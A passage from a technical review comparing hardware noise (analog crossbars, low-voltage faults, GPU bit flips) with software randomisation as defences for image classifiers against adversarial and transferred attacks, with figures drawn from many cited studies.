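Repeated decisions, on the other hand, can favour a defender with noisy hardware. A malware detector checks a running program repeatedly, so evasive malware has to escape every time. Suppose it always escapes the exact detector but a noisy one catches it on 20% of checks. If the checks are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten checks will catch it. False alarms also accumulate, so an extra 2% chance of one per check becomes 18% over ten checks.

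The simulated fault rates are also far from any the researchers measured. The highest rate in their Intel measurements was one fault in 100,000 multiplications, and the 10% rate in the simulation is 10,000 times higher. Their detector performs roughly 2,550 multiplications per decision, so at the measured rate about 97% of decisions would contain no fault. But in a late layer of VGG16, a larger network, each output sums 4,608 products, so the same rate would affect more than 4% of the outputs. How much those faults matter would depend on which bits they change.

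### Faults on an ordinary GPU

Most neural networks run on GPUs. In August 2026, Omidi and colleagues reported which bits change when the voltage is lowered on a consumer GPU, the NVIDIA RTX 3090. They multiplied two arrays of numbers a billion times at the normal voltage and again at the lowest stable voltage, then compared the results bit by bit.

Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, mostly among its less significant bits. Flipping the lowest of the 23 mantissa bits changes a number by about one part in ten million, and flipping the tenth-lowest changes it by less than one part in 8,000. Omidi and colleagues found that a trained network had nearly the same accuracy at the reduced voltage as at the normal voltage. They concluded that the individual faults were too small to alter predictions in a single pass.

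They therefore lowered the voltage only during training, where small errors can accumulate over millions of steps, and returned to the normal voltage for inference. They trained the image classifiers LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3. The normal voltage was 1.031 volts, and the lowest stable voltage was 0.806 volts for LeNet and MobileNetV3 and 0.837 volts for VGG-6.

In every case, the network trained at low voltage was more accurate under white-box PGD than the one trained normally, and the same held when both underwent adversarial training. The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the largest of the three. Omidi and colleagues suggest that its many layers absorb small errors before they reach the output. They did not craft attacks on a surrogate. They also do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, which matters because a tiny error early in training can lead to a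 different final network, just as a new random seed can.

Because the finished network computes exactly, its robustness is not evidence that noise at inference helps.

The measurements suggest that an ordinary GPU at a stable voltage is a poor source of protective noise during inference. The BFloat16 results support this, since the format introduces rounding errors throughout the network that are far larger than a flip in the lowest mantissa bits, yet it stopped none of the attacks that Guesmi and colleagues tried. The crossbar simulations showed that clean accuracy is an imperfect guide to robustness, but examples from an independently trained surrogate rarely lie close enough to the target's boundary for errors this small to matter.

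Lowering the voltage further is difficult on standard hardware. Omidi and colleagues could adjust it only in steps of 6 millivolts. If the GPU's fault rate rose as steeply as the Intel processor's, one step would multiply the rate by about 1,000, leaving little room between harmless faults and a crash. A purpose-built chip could reduce this problem by powering the arithmetic circuits separately, as Islam and colleagues propose for their detector, so that the control circuits keep working while the arithmetic circuits make errors.

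## Software randomisation and transferred attacks

A program can add random errors to a network running on an ordinary chip, and the engineer can choose their size and pattern instead of taking whatever the circuit produces. Most of the defences in this section date from 2017 to 2021, and attackers have since found ways around several of them. They differ in where the randomness enters the network:

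- At the input, the program resizes or shifts the image at random, or adds random noise to every pixel.
- In the activations (the values that pass from one layer to the next), it adds random numbers or switches some units off. Stochastic activation pruning switches units off with chances that depend on their size, and scales up those that remain.
- In the weights, it adds a small random error to each one. A related method keeps several trained networks and picks one at random for each request.
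- At the output, it adds random numbers to the final scores.

Where an error is added matters because later layers can turn early random noise into a systematic shift in the scores, while an error added to the final scores stays purely random.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues enlarged each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then placed it at random on a blank 331-pixel square. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. They started with 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. The random resizing and placement reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

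The adversarial examples came from noise-free copies of the target networks. With randomisation, all four networks, including Inception-v3, classified at least 96.9% of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples correctly. Large single-step attacks still worked. Under FGSM with the largest budget, randomisation raised a 101-layer ResNet's accuracy from 20.4% to 46.1%, so the attack still fooled it on more than half of the images.

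A follow-up test used no randomness. The attacker crafted each example to work with the image in three corners of a slightly larger square, and the defender always used the fourth corner, one pixel away. Inception-v3 still classified 97.2% of the DeepFool examples and 70.2% of the Carlini-Wagner examples correctly. Enlarging every image from 330 to 331 pixels worked better, with 99.4% and 97.8% classified correctly.

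The iterative attacks had overfitted to the exact alignment of the pixels, so any small change in alignment broke them, whether random or fixed. The protection therefore did not depend on unpredictability. An adversarial example that was crafted on an independently trained surrogate and also fools the target has already survived the switch to a different model, which is a much larger change than one pixel of padding.

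Xie and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who crafts each example on 21 versions of the image at once. On Inception-v3, the defence's accuracy fell to 81.3% against DeepFool and 62.9% against Carlini-Wagner. Against FGSM with the largest budget, its accuracy was 32.8%, only 2.4 points higher than the model's accuracy on the 21 versions the attacker used.

The best result for random resizing came from a public competition at NIPS 2017 that ran 107 defences against 156 attacks. An adversarially trained network with random resizing and padding classified 92.4% of the adversarial images correctly, compared with 77.3% for adversarial training alone. Many of the attacks were presumably crafted on other models, so the 15-point difference is relevant to transferred attacks. But the underlying network was publicly available, so contestants could also have crafted examples on its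 exact weights. The entry also averaged its answer over 30 random versions of each image and flipped half of them left to right, so the score does not isolate the effect of random resizing and padding.

### Averaging over the randomness

An attacker who knows about the randomness can plan for it. The standard method is expectation over transformation, which looks for an example that works on average over everything the defence might do. Suppose the defence applies a random transformation t to the image x before the network f classifies it. The attacker needs the gradient of the average loss, which equals the average of the individual gradients:

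> ∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)].

The right-hand side is easy to estimate by sampling:

1. Draw k random transformations from the distribution that the defence uses.
2. Apply each one to the current image, run the network, and compute the gradient with respect to the untransformed image.
3. Average the k gradients.
4. Move the image a small step in the direction that favours the wrong answer, keeping it within the perturbation budget.
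5. Repeat with new random draws until the example works reliably.

Averaging k = 10 gradients reduces the random error to about a third of that in a single gradient. The attacker needs to know the distribution of the randomness but not the draw the defence will use. For noise in the weights or activations, the attacker averages over draws of that noise instead.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied this method to random resizing and padding. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack on all 12,528 versions as computationally impossible, but sampling removes the need to try them all. With a perturbation budget of about 8/255, Athalye and co-authors made the network output their chosen wrong class on every image. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on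 all ten passes.

The two accuracy figures come from different attacks. Xie and colleagues measured the 32.8% under their own strongest attack, the single FGSM step crafted on 21 versions. The drop therefore shows how much stronger an attack was possible, but not how much of that improvement came from averaging alone.

Stochastic activation pruning failed in the same way. Its developers had tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the model answered wrongly ten times out of ten.

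These attackers had the target's weights, so the results do not measure transfer from a surrogate, but the same procedure also works on a surrogate. Ge and colleagues did something similar when they crafted an attack on eight models at once, using a set of models instead of a set of transformations. An example that fools a surrogate under many random disturbances should be harder for the target's own noise to undo.

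### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Athalye and colleagues left out defences that come with a mathematical proof. Randomised smoothing is one such defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its best-known guarantee in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the network many times with fresh noise each time, and returns the most common answer.

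Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that one noisy pass returns the most common class, and let p_B be an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The most common answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an L₂ length below

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is called the certified radius.

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation of length r shifts the centre of the distribution of noisy images by r. The leading class loses the most probability when its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, in which case its probability falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). A rival class's probability can rise from p_B to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two probabilities are equal when r = R, so no shorter perturbation can change the leading class.

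Suppose σ = 0.25, the leading class wins at least 90% of noisy passes, and no other class wins more than 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28,

> R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so changing each of them by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an L₂ length of 0.22, which this certificate covers. Changing each by 4/255 produces a length of 0.87, which is well outside it.

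The proof depends only on the length of the perturbation, not on how the attacker found it. A valid certificate therefore covers any perturbation within the radius, whether it was crafted on the target, on a surrogate or on another noisy device, even if the attacker knows the weights and the noise distribution.

However, the guarantee applies to the most common answer across passes, not to the answer from a single pass. At the edge of the radius, the leading class may be the answer in only half of the passes, so a system that runs the network once does not have this protection. The operator must also estimate p_A from a limited number of passes. Even if all 100 passes agree, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 93.3%.

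A certificate also does not show that smoothing made the model more robust. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from the image, then p_A = Φ(d/σ) and R equals d. The noise-free copy already resists every perturbation shorter than d, so smoothing adds a proof but no robustness. This agrees with the earlier calculation, where a majority vote at a flat boundary gave the noise-free answer. Smoothing can be more robust than the copy only where the boundary is curved or irregular. It can also certify a wrong answer, because the proof shows only that the answer does not change.

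### Random weights and random models

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, tested weight noise alongside a pool of separately trained networks. The weight noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 and hardly affected clean accuracy, which fell from 84.0% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10. The networks in the pool had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The attacker had full access to one network from the pool, and the defender classified inputs with one chosen at random.

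The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks. The constant κ sets how far past the decision boundary the attacker aims.

| κ | Average L₂ change | Attacked network | Attacked network with weight noise | Network chosen from a pool of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.0% | 69.7% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 72.9% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 58.9% |

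The fourth column shows how weight noise performed against attacks crafted on the noise-free copy. At κ = 0, noise corrected about 70% of the examples, but when the attacker raised κ slightly, the protection nearly disappeared. The pattern was the same for handwritten digits, where noise corrected 66.3% at κ = 0 and 0.0% at κ = 5. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 74.2% from weight noise, which is also for κ = 0, in an untargeted attack on handwritten digits.

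Untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 lost their effect more gradually under weight noise, with accuracies of 68.6%, 63.9%, 48.1% and 27.4% at the same four values of κ. Accuracy changes in the same direction, but the size of κ's effect depends on the kind of attack.

The last column measures transfer between independently trained networks without any noise. The defence could have randomly picked the attacked network to answer, but the results varied so little between runs that this probably did not happen. Clean accuracy was about 84%, so at κ = 0 the attack lowered the other network's accuracy by only about three points, and even perfect noise could have recovered no more than that. The pool works because the attacker's examples never transferred well, although Zhou and colleagues present both methods as ways to break transfer through randomness. A defender who always answered with the same secret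 network would get about the same result against a single attack.

The paper also reports that a vote among ten noisy copies was right on 50.4% of images at κ = 5. This is hard to reconcile with the 8.9% accuracy of one noisy copy. A class needs at least two of the ten votes to win, so being right on 50.4% of images would require at least about 10% of all votes to be correct. The two tests may have used different settings, and the result is weak evidence that voting helps.

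Weight noise also gave large gains against PGD, raising accuracy from 37.8% for the copy to 76.9% in an untargeted test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03. But PGD normally does much more damage than this to an undefended network, as it did at a far smaller budget in the crossbar study by Roy and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over random networks, which they acknowledge is a poor way to attack a single fixed network.

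In the test closest to the main question, the attacker crafted examples on ten networks together. When the defender classified them with ten other networks drawn from a pool of 100, the attack mostly failed at κ = 0 but worked much better at κ = 10 and above. The researchers then added noise to the weights of the defender's networks. Stronger noise lowered accuracy at κ = 0 and raised it at higher values of κ.

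This fits the margin argument that noise hurts when most attacks fail and helps when many succeed. The paper does not make clear whether the noisy networks were the ten that the attacker had used or the other ten, and it gives the results only in a chart. Stronger noise also lowered clean accuracy.

### Noise at the output

Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, added random numbers to the probabilities that a network returns. The target of this defence is an attacker who estimates gradients from queries. To find the effect of one pixel, such an attacker raises and lowers it by a tiny amount h and computes

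> gᵢ = [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h),

where eᵢ selects pixel i. With h = 0.0001, the attacker divides by 0.0002. An independent random error of 0.001 in each loss value then produces an error of about 7 in the estimated gradient, which can easily drown the true value.

On ImageNet, output noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the success rate of one such attack, ZOO, from 69% to 3%. Two other query attacks still succeeded 73% and 58% of the time at that noise level, and ten times as much noise reduced their success rates to 2% and 7%. Averaging repeated queries did not make ZOO effective again in its usual form, but it helped a version with a different optimisation method.

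None of this affects an adversarial example already crafted on a surrogate model. Suppose the wrong class leads the correct one by 0.05, and each probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise then reverses their order on only about 0.02% of passes. No network layers follow the noise, so it acts as it does in the flat model.

Park and colleagues also trained with output noise, adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the logits and removing it at inference. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained this way had an accuracy of 94.38% on clean images and 88.07% under PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, but 0.0% under PGD with a loss based on the difference between scores. Training had pushed the correct class's logit so far above the others that the cross-entropy loss probably gave the attacker almost no gradient.

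Park and colleagues then tried surrogate attacks, in which the attacker had the target's architecture and training data, trained a separate network, and submitted the examples that fooled it to the target. The attack was very successful when the attacker trained the surrogate without noise, but the success rate fell sharply when the attacker imitated the defender and trained with output noise. The paper shows these rates only in a chart. Park and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks easily defeat the method, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training.

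Adversarial examples crafted on an ordinary surrogate, without the noise defence, fooled both the surrogate and the defended network. They should have failed on the defended network if noise during training had made it respond to different features. The ordinary surrogate provided the gradients that the defended network concealed. A surrogate that imitated the defence was less useful to the attacker because its gradients became as uninformative as the defended network's.

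The defended network ran without noise, so the experiment does not test noise at inference. It does undermine a common conclusion from white-box tests, because a network that resists gradient attacks because noise has spoiled its gradients may still be vulnerable to examples from another model. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign when such examples succeed more often than a white-box attack, since an attacker with the target's weights should always do at least as well as one without them. One defence in their study, which converts pixel values into strings of bits, kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples from another model.

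Park and colleagues also tried adding noise inside the network, and kept it on at inference because accuracy fell without it. With noise after every convolutional layer, the network correctly classified 86.92% of clean images and none of the PGD examples. The attacker had full access to the network, so a surrogate attack might have succeeded less often, but noise in many layers evidently does not guarantee robustness.

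### Noise shaped by the attack

Random noise usually has the same strength in every direction. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether noise works better when it is strongest in the directions in which attacks move the activations. The idea comes from neuroscience. Brain cells respond differently each time the same image is shown, and their variations are often correlated.

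They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and recorded the activations of one layer for clean and altered versions of each image. They used the differences to compute a covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit's activation shifts and which units shift together. They added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. For comparison, they used noise of the same total strength that was either uncorrelated between units (diagonal) or equally strong in every unit (uniform).

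| Test | Correlated noise | Diagonal noise | Uniform noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, a self-tuning form of PGD, ε = 0.16 | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack, ε = 0.16 | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Strong motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

In the text, Preble and colleagues report 55% for correlated noise under AutoPGD at almost the same budget. That figure is probably for ε = 0.10, where they report 55% elsewhere.

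Noise shaped by one gradient attack protected about equally well against the others. Noise shaped by Gaussian disturbance of the images was nearly as good. Under AutoPGD at ε = 0.04, it gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for noise shaped by AutoPGD itself. At ε = 0.18, it gave the higher accuracy, 33% compared with 25%. Noise shaped by the Square Attack protected less well against strong gradient attacks.

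By contrast, noise shaped by a natural change to an image, such as motion blur, rotation or a black square over part of it, helped against that change but hardly at all against others, except closely related ones such as snow and increased brightness. Preble and colleagues suggest that adversarial attacks share a common structure, which would explain why a defender does not need to know the exact attack in advance.

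In this study, the noise pattern carries over from one attack method to another, but the main experiments do not include examples crafted on another model. If such examples move the target's activations in the same directions as the attacks tested here, correlated noise should help against them too, but that is untested. Retraining also taught the later layers to ignore variation in the noisy directions, so some of the benefit might remain with the noise switched off. Ordinary adversarial training did better than correlated noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% under PGD at ε = 0.1.

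### Noise as a detector

*Beyond False Stability* (June 2026) studies CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. Adding noise to an image moves its vector, and the paper calls the distance it moves "drift". Under weak noise, adversarial images drift less than clean ones, which makes them look deceptively stable. Under strong noise, they drift much more than clean ones. The paper reports this reversal for several kinds of noise and for attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

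In CLIP, a little noise disturbs adversarial examples less than it disturbs ordinary images, which complicates the idea that such examples are fragile. PGD examples far inside the wrong class could behave this way, as could examples in a small misclassified region that is still wider than the noise. A noise level chosen to preserve clean accuracy may therefore be too weak to undo the attack.

*Beyond False Stability* proposes measuring drift under strong noise and switching on an existing random defence only when the drift looks adversarial, so it leaves most clean images unaffected. In the invented test from earlier, noise gained 8 points on adversarial images and lost 4 on clean ones, so it helped overall only if more than a third of the inputs were adversarial. Suppose a detector flags 90% of adversarial images and 10% of clean ones, and that the flagged images are typical of their kind.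 The gain becomes 7.2 points and the loss 0.4, so the defence helps overall once more than about 5% of inputs are adversarial.

A detector of this kind would help against surrogate attacks only if transferred examples show the same drift. They may not, because they were not fitted to the target's representations, and many that succeed may lie in less extreme positions than white-box examples.

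## Hardware noise compared with software randomisation

A chip's noise is a reason to choose it only if it protects a model better than a few lines of code can. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* tests simulated crossbars and software defences on the same adversarial examples. It appears to be the only comparison of the two that includes surrogate attacks, although the surrogates were trained on scores from a noise-free copy of the model.

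### The same attacks on crossbars and software

Two of the three software defences, stochastic activation pruning and random padding, use randomness. The third is deterministic and rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels (a 4-bit input). The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes the most distorted of the three crossbars (NF 0.26). The attacker did not know about any of the defences.

| Image set | Defence | Clean images | PGD from surrogates, 4/255 | PGD from the noise-free copy, 1/255 | PGD from the noise-free copy, 2/255 |
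|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.44 | 18.91 | 19.64 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Crossbar | 88.34 | 30.35 | 54.98 | 17.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit inputs | 89.84 | 31.89 | 55.29 | 14.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Activation pruning | 79.76 | 40.19 | 64.26 | 44.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 71.42 | 9.88 | 5.78 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Crossbar | 55.48 | 12.59 | 28.47 | 8.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4-bit inputs | 64.20 | 17.07 | 30.45 | 8.94 |
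| CIFAR-100 | Activation pruning | 44.41 | 17.60 | 32.40 | 20.14 |
| ImageNet | None | 69.56 | – | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet | Crossbar | 62.50 | – | 10.30 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 4-bit inputs | 67.10 | – | 9.60 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet | Random padding | 65.10 | – | 44.30 | 33.50 |

On both CIFAR sets, 4-bit inputs gave higher accuracy than the crossbar on clean images and on adversarial examples crafted on surrogate models. By the break-even rule used earlier, 4-bit inputs raise overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 once surrogate attacks make up about 17% of all inputs, compared with 26% for the crossbar. On CIFAR-100, the shares are 50% for 4-bit inputs and 85% for the crossbar.

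Activation pruning resisted the surrogate attacks best but lost the most clean accuracy, so its break-even shares are 37% and 78%. Roy and colleagues did not tune the defences to equal clean accuracy, and milder pruning might have given a better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

Random padding's large lead on ImageNet probably would not carry over to surrogate attacks. Xie and colleagues found that iterative attacks overfit to exact pixel alignment, which padding disturbs. Under the Square Attack, crafted on the noise-free copy at 4/255, accuracy was 46.10% with random padding, 53.10% with the crossbar and 56.90% with 4-bit inputs.

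Rounding to 16 levels leaves them 17 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 4 steps moves about 4 pixels in 17 to a new level, each by 17 steps. This keeps the average change at 4 steps but concentrates it on fewer pixels, in a pattern the attacker did not choose. The rounding error is repeatable and depends on the image, like the simulated crossbar's error. A gain of 11 or 12 points against these surrogates therefore does not require analog physics or randomness.

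### A comparison that favours crossbars

Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about 4-bit inputs. They report that VGG16 on CIFAR-100 was more robust with simulated 32 by 32 crossbars than with 4-bit inputs, by about 15 points under FGSM and 12 under PGD. They generated the attacks on the noise-free copy of the model.

They again measure adversarial loss, which can improve just because a network gets more clean images wrong. This measure reverses the ranking in the table too. On CIFAR-100 under PGD at 2/255, adversarial loss is 47.21 points for the crossbar and 55.26 for 4-bit inputs, so the crossbar seems 8 points more robust, although it was less accurate both with and without the attack.

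The two studies also used different networks and circuits, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' more conductive devices should make larger errors. These could give more protection but also reduce clean accuracy more, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for this comparison. QUANOS, a software method that chooses a separate numerical precision for each layer, did 18 to 22 points better than their crossbars under PGD and about 4 points worse under FGSM.

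Majumdar and colleagues tested simulated low-voltage errors and a median filter, which smooths the image, as detectors of adversarial images. On ImageNet, the errors detected 85.20% of adversarial images and the filter 79.40%, while the two methods handled 92.93% and 93.80% of unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the errors detected fewer adversarial images than the filter, 81.25% against 85.40%, and the two methods handled 93.50% and 93.20% of unaltered images correctly. Combining the methods raised detection to 91.60% on ImageNet and 89.50% on CIFAR-10, but lowered correct handling of unaltered images to 90.40% and 91.70%. These attacks were also crafted on a noise-free copy of the model, so the results provide little evidence about attacks crafted on surrogate models.

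### Crossbar errors and Gaussian noise

Tao and colleagues asked whether ordinary random noise could replace a crossbar's errors. They ran 1,000 images through exact hardware and through the simulated crossbar, and recorded the difference at the output of each layer. They then ran the network on exact hardware, adding to each layer Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as those differences. In a second version, they also matched the mean.

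The network below is a ten-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. The adversarial examples are crafted with PGD on a noise-free copy of the network. The crossbar gains are for an attack budget of 8/255, while each Gaussian gain is the highest at any attack budget.

| Source of error | Robustness gain, NF 0.14 | Robustness gain, NF 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbar | 7.92 points | 11.59 points |
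| Gaussian noise, same standard deviation | 3.65 points | 4.78 points |
| Gaussian noise, same mean and standard deviation | 3.53 points | 4.85 points |

Clean accuracy was 84.55% on exact hardware, 80.45% on the NF 0.14 crossbar and 75.98% on the NF 0.26 crossbar. Tao and colleagues say that the Gaussian noise also lowered clean accuracy but do not report by how much. If the noise lowered clean accuracy less than the crossbar did, that may explain part of the difference in protection.

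They conclude that arbitrary noise cannot reproduce the crossbar's robustness, but matching one mean and one standard deviation per layer leaves out most of the structure in the errors. Suppose a crossbar shrinks outputs of 10 and −10 to 9 and −9. The errors, −1 and +1, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation would be as likely to enlarge each output as to shrink it, and would change on every pass. The experiment therefore suggests that the pattern of the errors matters, as Preble and colleagues also found when they shaped noise to match the directions of attacks.

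It cannot show that the errors must come from physical hardware, because the "crossbar" was itself a program.

### Does it matter that the noise is physical?

Once an attacker has finished an adversarial example, the result depends only on the example and the errors the target makes while processing it. A program that draws errors from the same distribution, including any dependence on the input or on earlier passes, will give the correct answer as often as the hardware does. Physical noise therefore gives no more protection than matching software noise against a finished example from an exact surrogate. Consistent with this, Lammie and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at similar rates on their phase-change memory chip and on a statistical model of it.

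Hardware noise may still offer secrecy, variation between devices and lower overhead than software randomisation. The first two matter mainly against an attacker who tries to learn the target's errors, which an attacker with an exact surrogate does not need to do.

Differences between devices can stop an attacker from using an adversarial example crafted on one purchased chip against a million others. The low-voltage errors that Majumdar and colleagues rely on vary from chip to chip, but errors from wire resistance and approximate multipliers hardly vary. Software can provide the same variety if the manufacturer gives each device a secret random number, which the program uses to generate a fixed change to the model's weights.

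If software randomisation relies on a secret number stored in memory, an attacker might find it. A chip's physical errors don't need to be stored, but someone with the chip can measure them. Roy and colleagues argue that outsiders would struggle to access the outputs of individual crossbars, and that a manufacturer might not disclose the technology. However, their own attacker needed only the final scores to defeat the crossbar on CIFAR-10.

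How well secrecy works depends on where the chip is. A cloud provider can limit the number of queries and return labels without scores. Majumdar and colleagues designed their defence for devices such as phones and self-driving cars, which an attacker can buy and test for as long as they like. An attacker with access to the internal circuits could also estimate the effective weights, as Lammie and colleagues did.

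Drift makes such measurements go out of date. An attack fitted to last week's errors may work less well today, which helps the defender, but the defender's own tests go out of date too, and clean accuracy falls. Timing faults also change with temperature. A software defence keeps the same noise distribution until someone changes the program.

### What the noise costs

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the crossbars gave less protection than the software defences, but point out that the crossbars' errors need no extra computation. This is an advantage over methods that run a network several times, but only a small one over 4-bit inputs, since rounding pixels takes almost no computation.

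Random noise can also be cheap on a digital chip. Ganesan, Karyofyllis and colleagues (2023), in *DINAR*, studied small accelerators that have no general-purpose processor to produce it. One option is to build a generator that turns two uniform random numbers, U₀ and U₁, into a Gaussian one:

> G = σ · √(−2 ln U₀) · sin(2πU₁).

The generator needs circuits to compute logarithms, square roots and sines. DINAR avoids them by computing the noise in advance, storing it in memory next to the weights, and picking entries at random. The table shows the estimated additions to an accelerator with no noise, based on circuit designs.

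| Use | Source of noise | Extra chip area | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust inference | Generator | 8.05% | 0.2% |
| Robust inference | Stored noise | 0.26% | Under 0.1% |
| Private training | Generator | 9.38% | 8.15% |
| Private training | Stored noise | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The savings in the paper's abstract, 23 times less area and 40 times less energy, are for private training, which uses noise to protect the people whose data trained the model. For robust inference, the generator adds only 0.2% to the energy used, so replacing it with a chip's own noise would save almost no energy. The inference design adds noise only once, just before the final layer. Adding it in every layer would use more energy.

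That choice also limits the noise's effect on transferred examples. The final layer is linear, so Gaussian noise before it becomes Gaussian noise in the scores. If a wrong class scores highest on exact hardware, the correct class scores highest on fewer than half of noisy passes, as in the flat model. Ganesan and colleagues report that this method had the highest accuracy under FGSM and PGD, with clean accuracy within 1% of the unprotected network. But they trained the network to work with the noise, so the benefit may come mostly from its weights or from the noise disrupting the attacker's gradients. They did not test examples crafted on surrogate models.

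Majumdar and colleagues measured an energy saving of about 30% from lowering the voltage on an FPGA. Their correction method used 71.6% of the normal energy at 0.660 volts and 67.0% at 0.652 volts. Faults began at about 0.660 volts, so a chip running just above that point would save nearly as much without making errors. Most of the saving comes from removing the voltage safety margin, and lowering the voltage far enough to cause errors adds only a few percentage points. No single run showed both benefits, because the energy figures came from the FPGA and the robustness figures from simulated errors.

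Detection uses more energy and time than correction because it needs a second pass at normal voltage. The two passes together use about 70% more energy than one ordinary pass and take twice as long. Majumdar and colleagues took the median filter from Feature Squeezing, a software detector whose overhead they put at three to four times when it uses all its filters.

### Saving energy by approximating part of the network

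Liu, Hou and colleagues, in *SINAI*, combine a software defence with a chip design that makes it cheaper to run. For each layer, the chip first computes a rough version of the output,

> Z̃ = W̃PX + b̃,

where X is the input, P is a fixed random matrix that compresses it, and W̃ and b̃ are trained values stored with 4 bits. Wherever the rough output is large, the chip computes the exact value instead. Elsewhere it keeps the approximation, and Liu and colleagues call the difference from the exact value noise. They found that on the two CIFAR sets a network could tolerate this in about 90% of its activations without losing clean accuracy.

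They compared the method with adversarial training alone and with random projection filters, a software noise defence, on a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. They tested each defence using AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.84% | 52.29% |
| With random projection filters | 86.49% | 57.31% |
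| With SINAI, 90% approximated | 86.56% | 68.98% |

An informed attacker removed most of a similar gain on the smaller ResNet-18. SINAI raised that network's accuracy under ordinary PGD from 52.53% to 67.27%, a gain of 14.74 points. When PGD took the approximation into account, accuracy was 56.21%, a gain of 3.68 points. Clean accuracy was 82.37% with SINAI, compared with 81.71% for adversarial training alone.

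Liu and colleagues also tried averaging gradients over ten passes, which left accuracy almost unchanged at 67.78%. They attribute this to the two sources of noise in their method. A simpler explanation is that P is fixed and the same image always produces the same approximation, as with approximate multipliers, so averaging repeated passes gives the attacker no new information. Their experiments did not include attacks from an independently trained surrogate.

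In simulation, the design was up to 7.8 times faster and up to 5.56 times more energy-efficient than a conventional accelerator. These gains come from skipping exact calculations, and they shrink on harder tasks. On ImageNet, only about half of a ResNet-50's activations could be approximated without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. At that level, the simulated speed-up was 1.6 to 1.8 times.

### Who can adjust the noise

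A programmer can change the strength of software noise for each layer or switch it off for a single image. SINAI offers similar control through the share of activations it approximates. A crossbar's error depends mainly on its size and the resistance of its devices, which engineers choose before they build it.

Hardware noise makes it harder to adjust training and hardware together, because an engineer who tunes the training on exact hardware could easily choose the wrong network for the chip. Tao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 network with an adversarial budget of 2/255 and another with 6/255. On exact hardware, the two had almost the same accuracy under PGD at 2/255. On the NF 0.26 crossbar, the network trained at 2/255 was more accurate than the other by about 8 points under that attack and 12 points on clean images.

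An operator can partly control hardware noise after manufacture by changing the voltage. In Majumdar and colleagues' simulations on ImageNet, raising the error rate from 0.02% to 2% increased average detection of adversarial examples from 81% to 97%, but the share of unaltered images handled correctly fell to 80% at the highest rate. On their FPGA, the voltages that produced usable errors spanned only about 12 millivolts. This range differs from chip to chip, so they propose that the manufacturer measure it for each chip and that the device then briefly retrain its own model on less than 0.6% of the training images.

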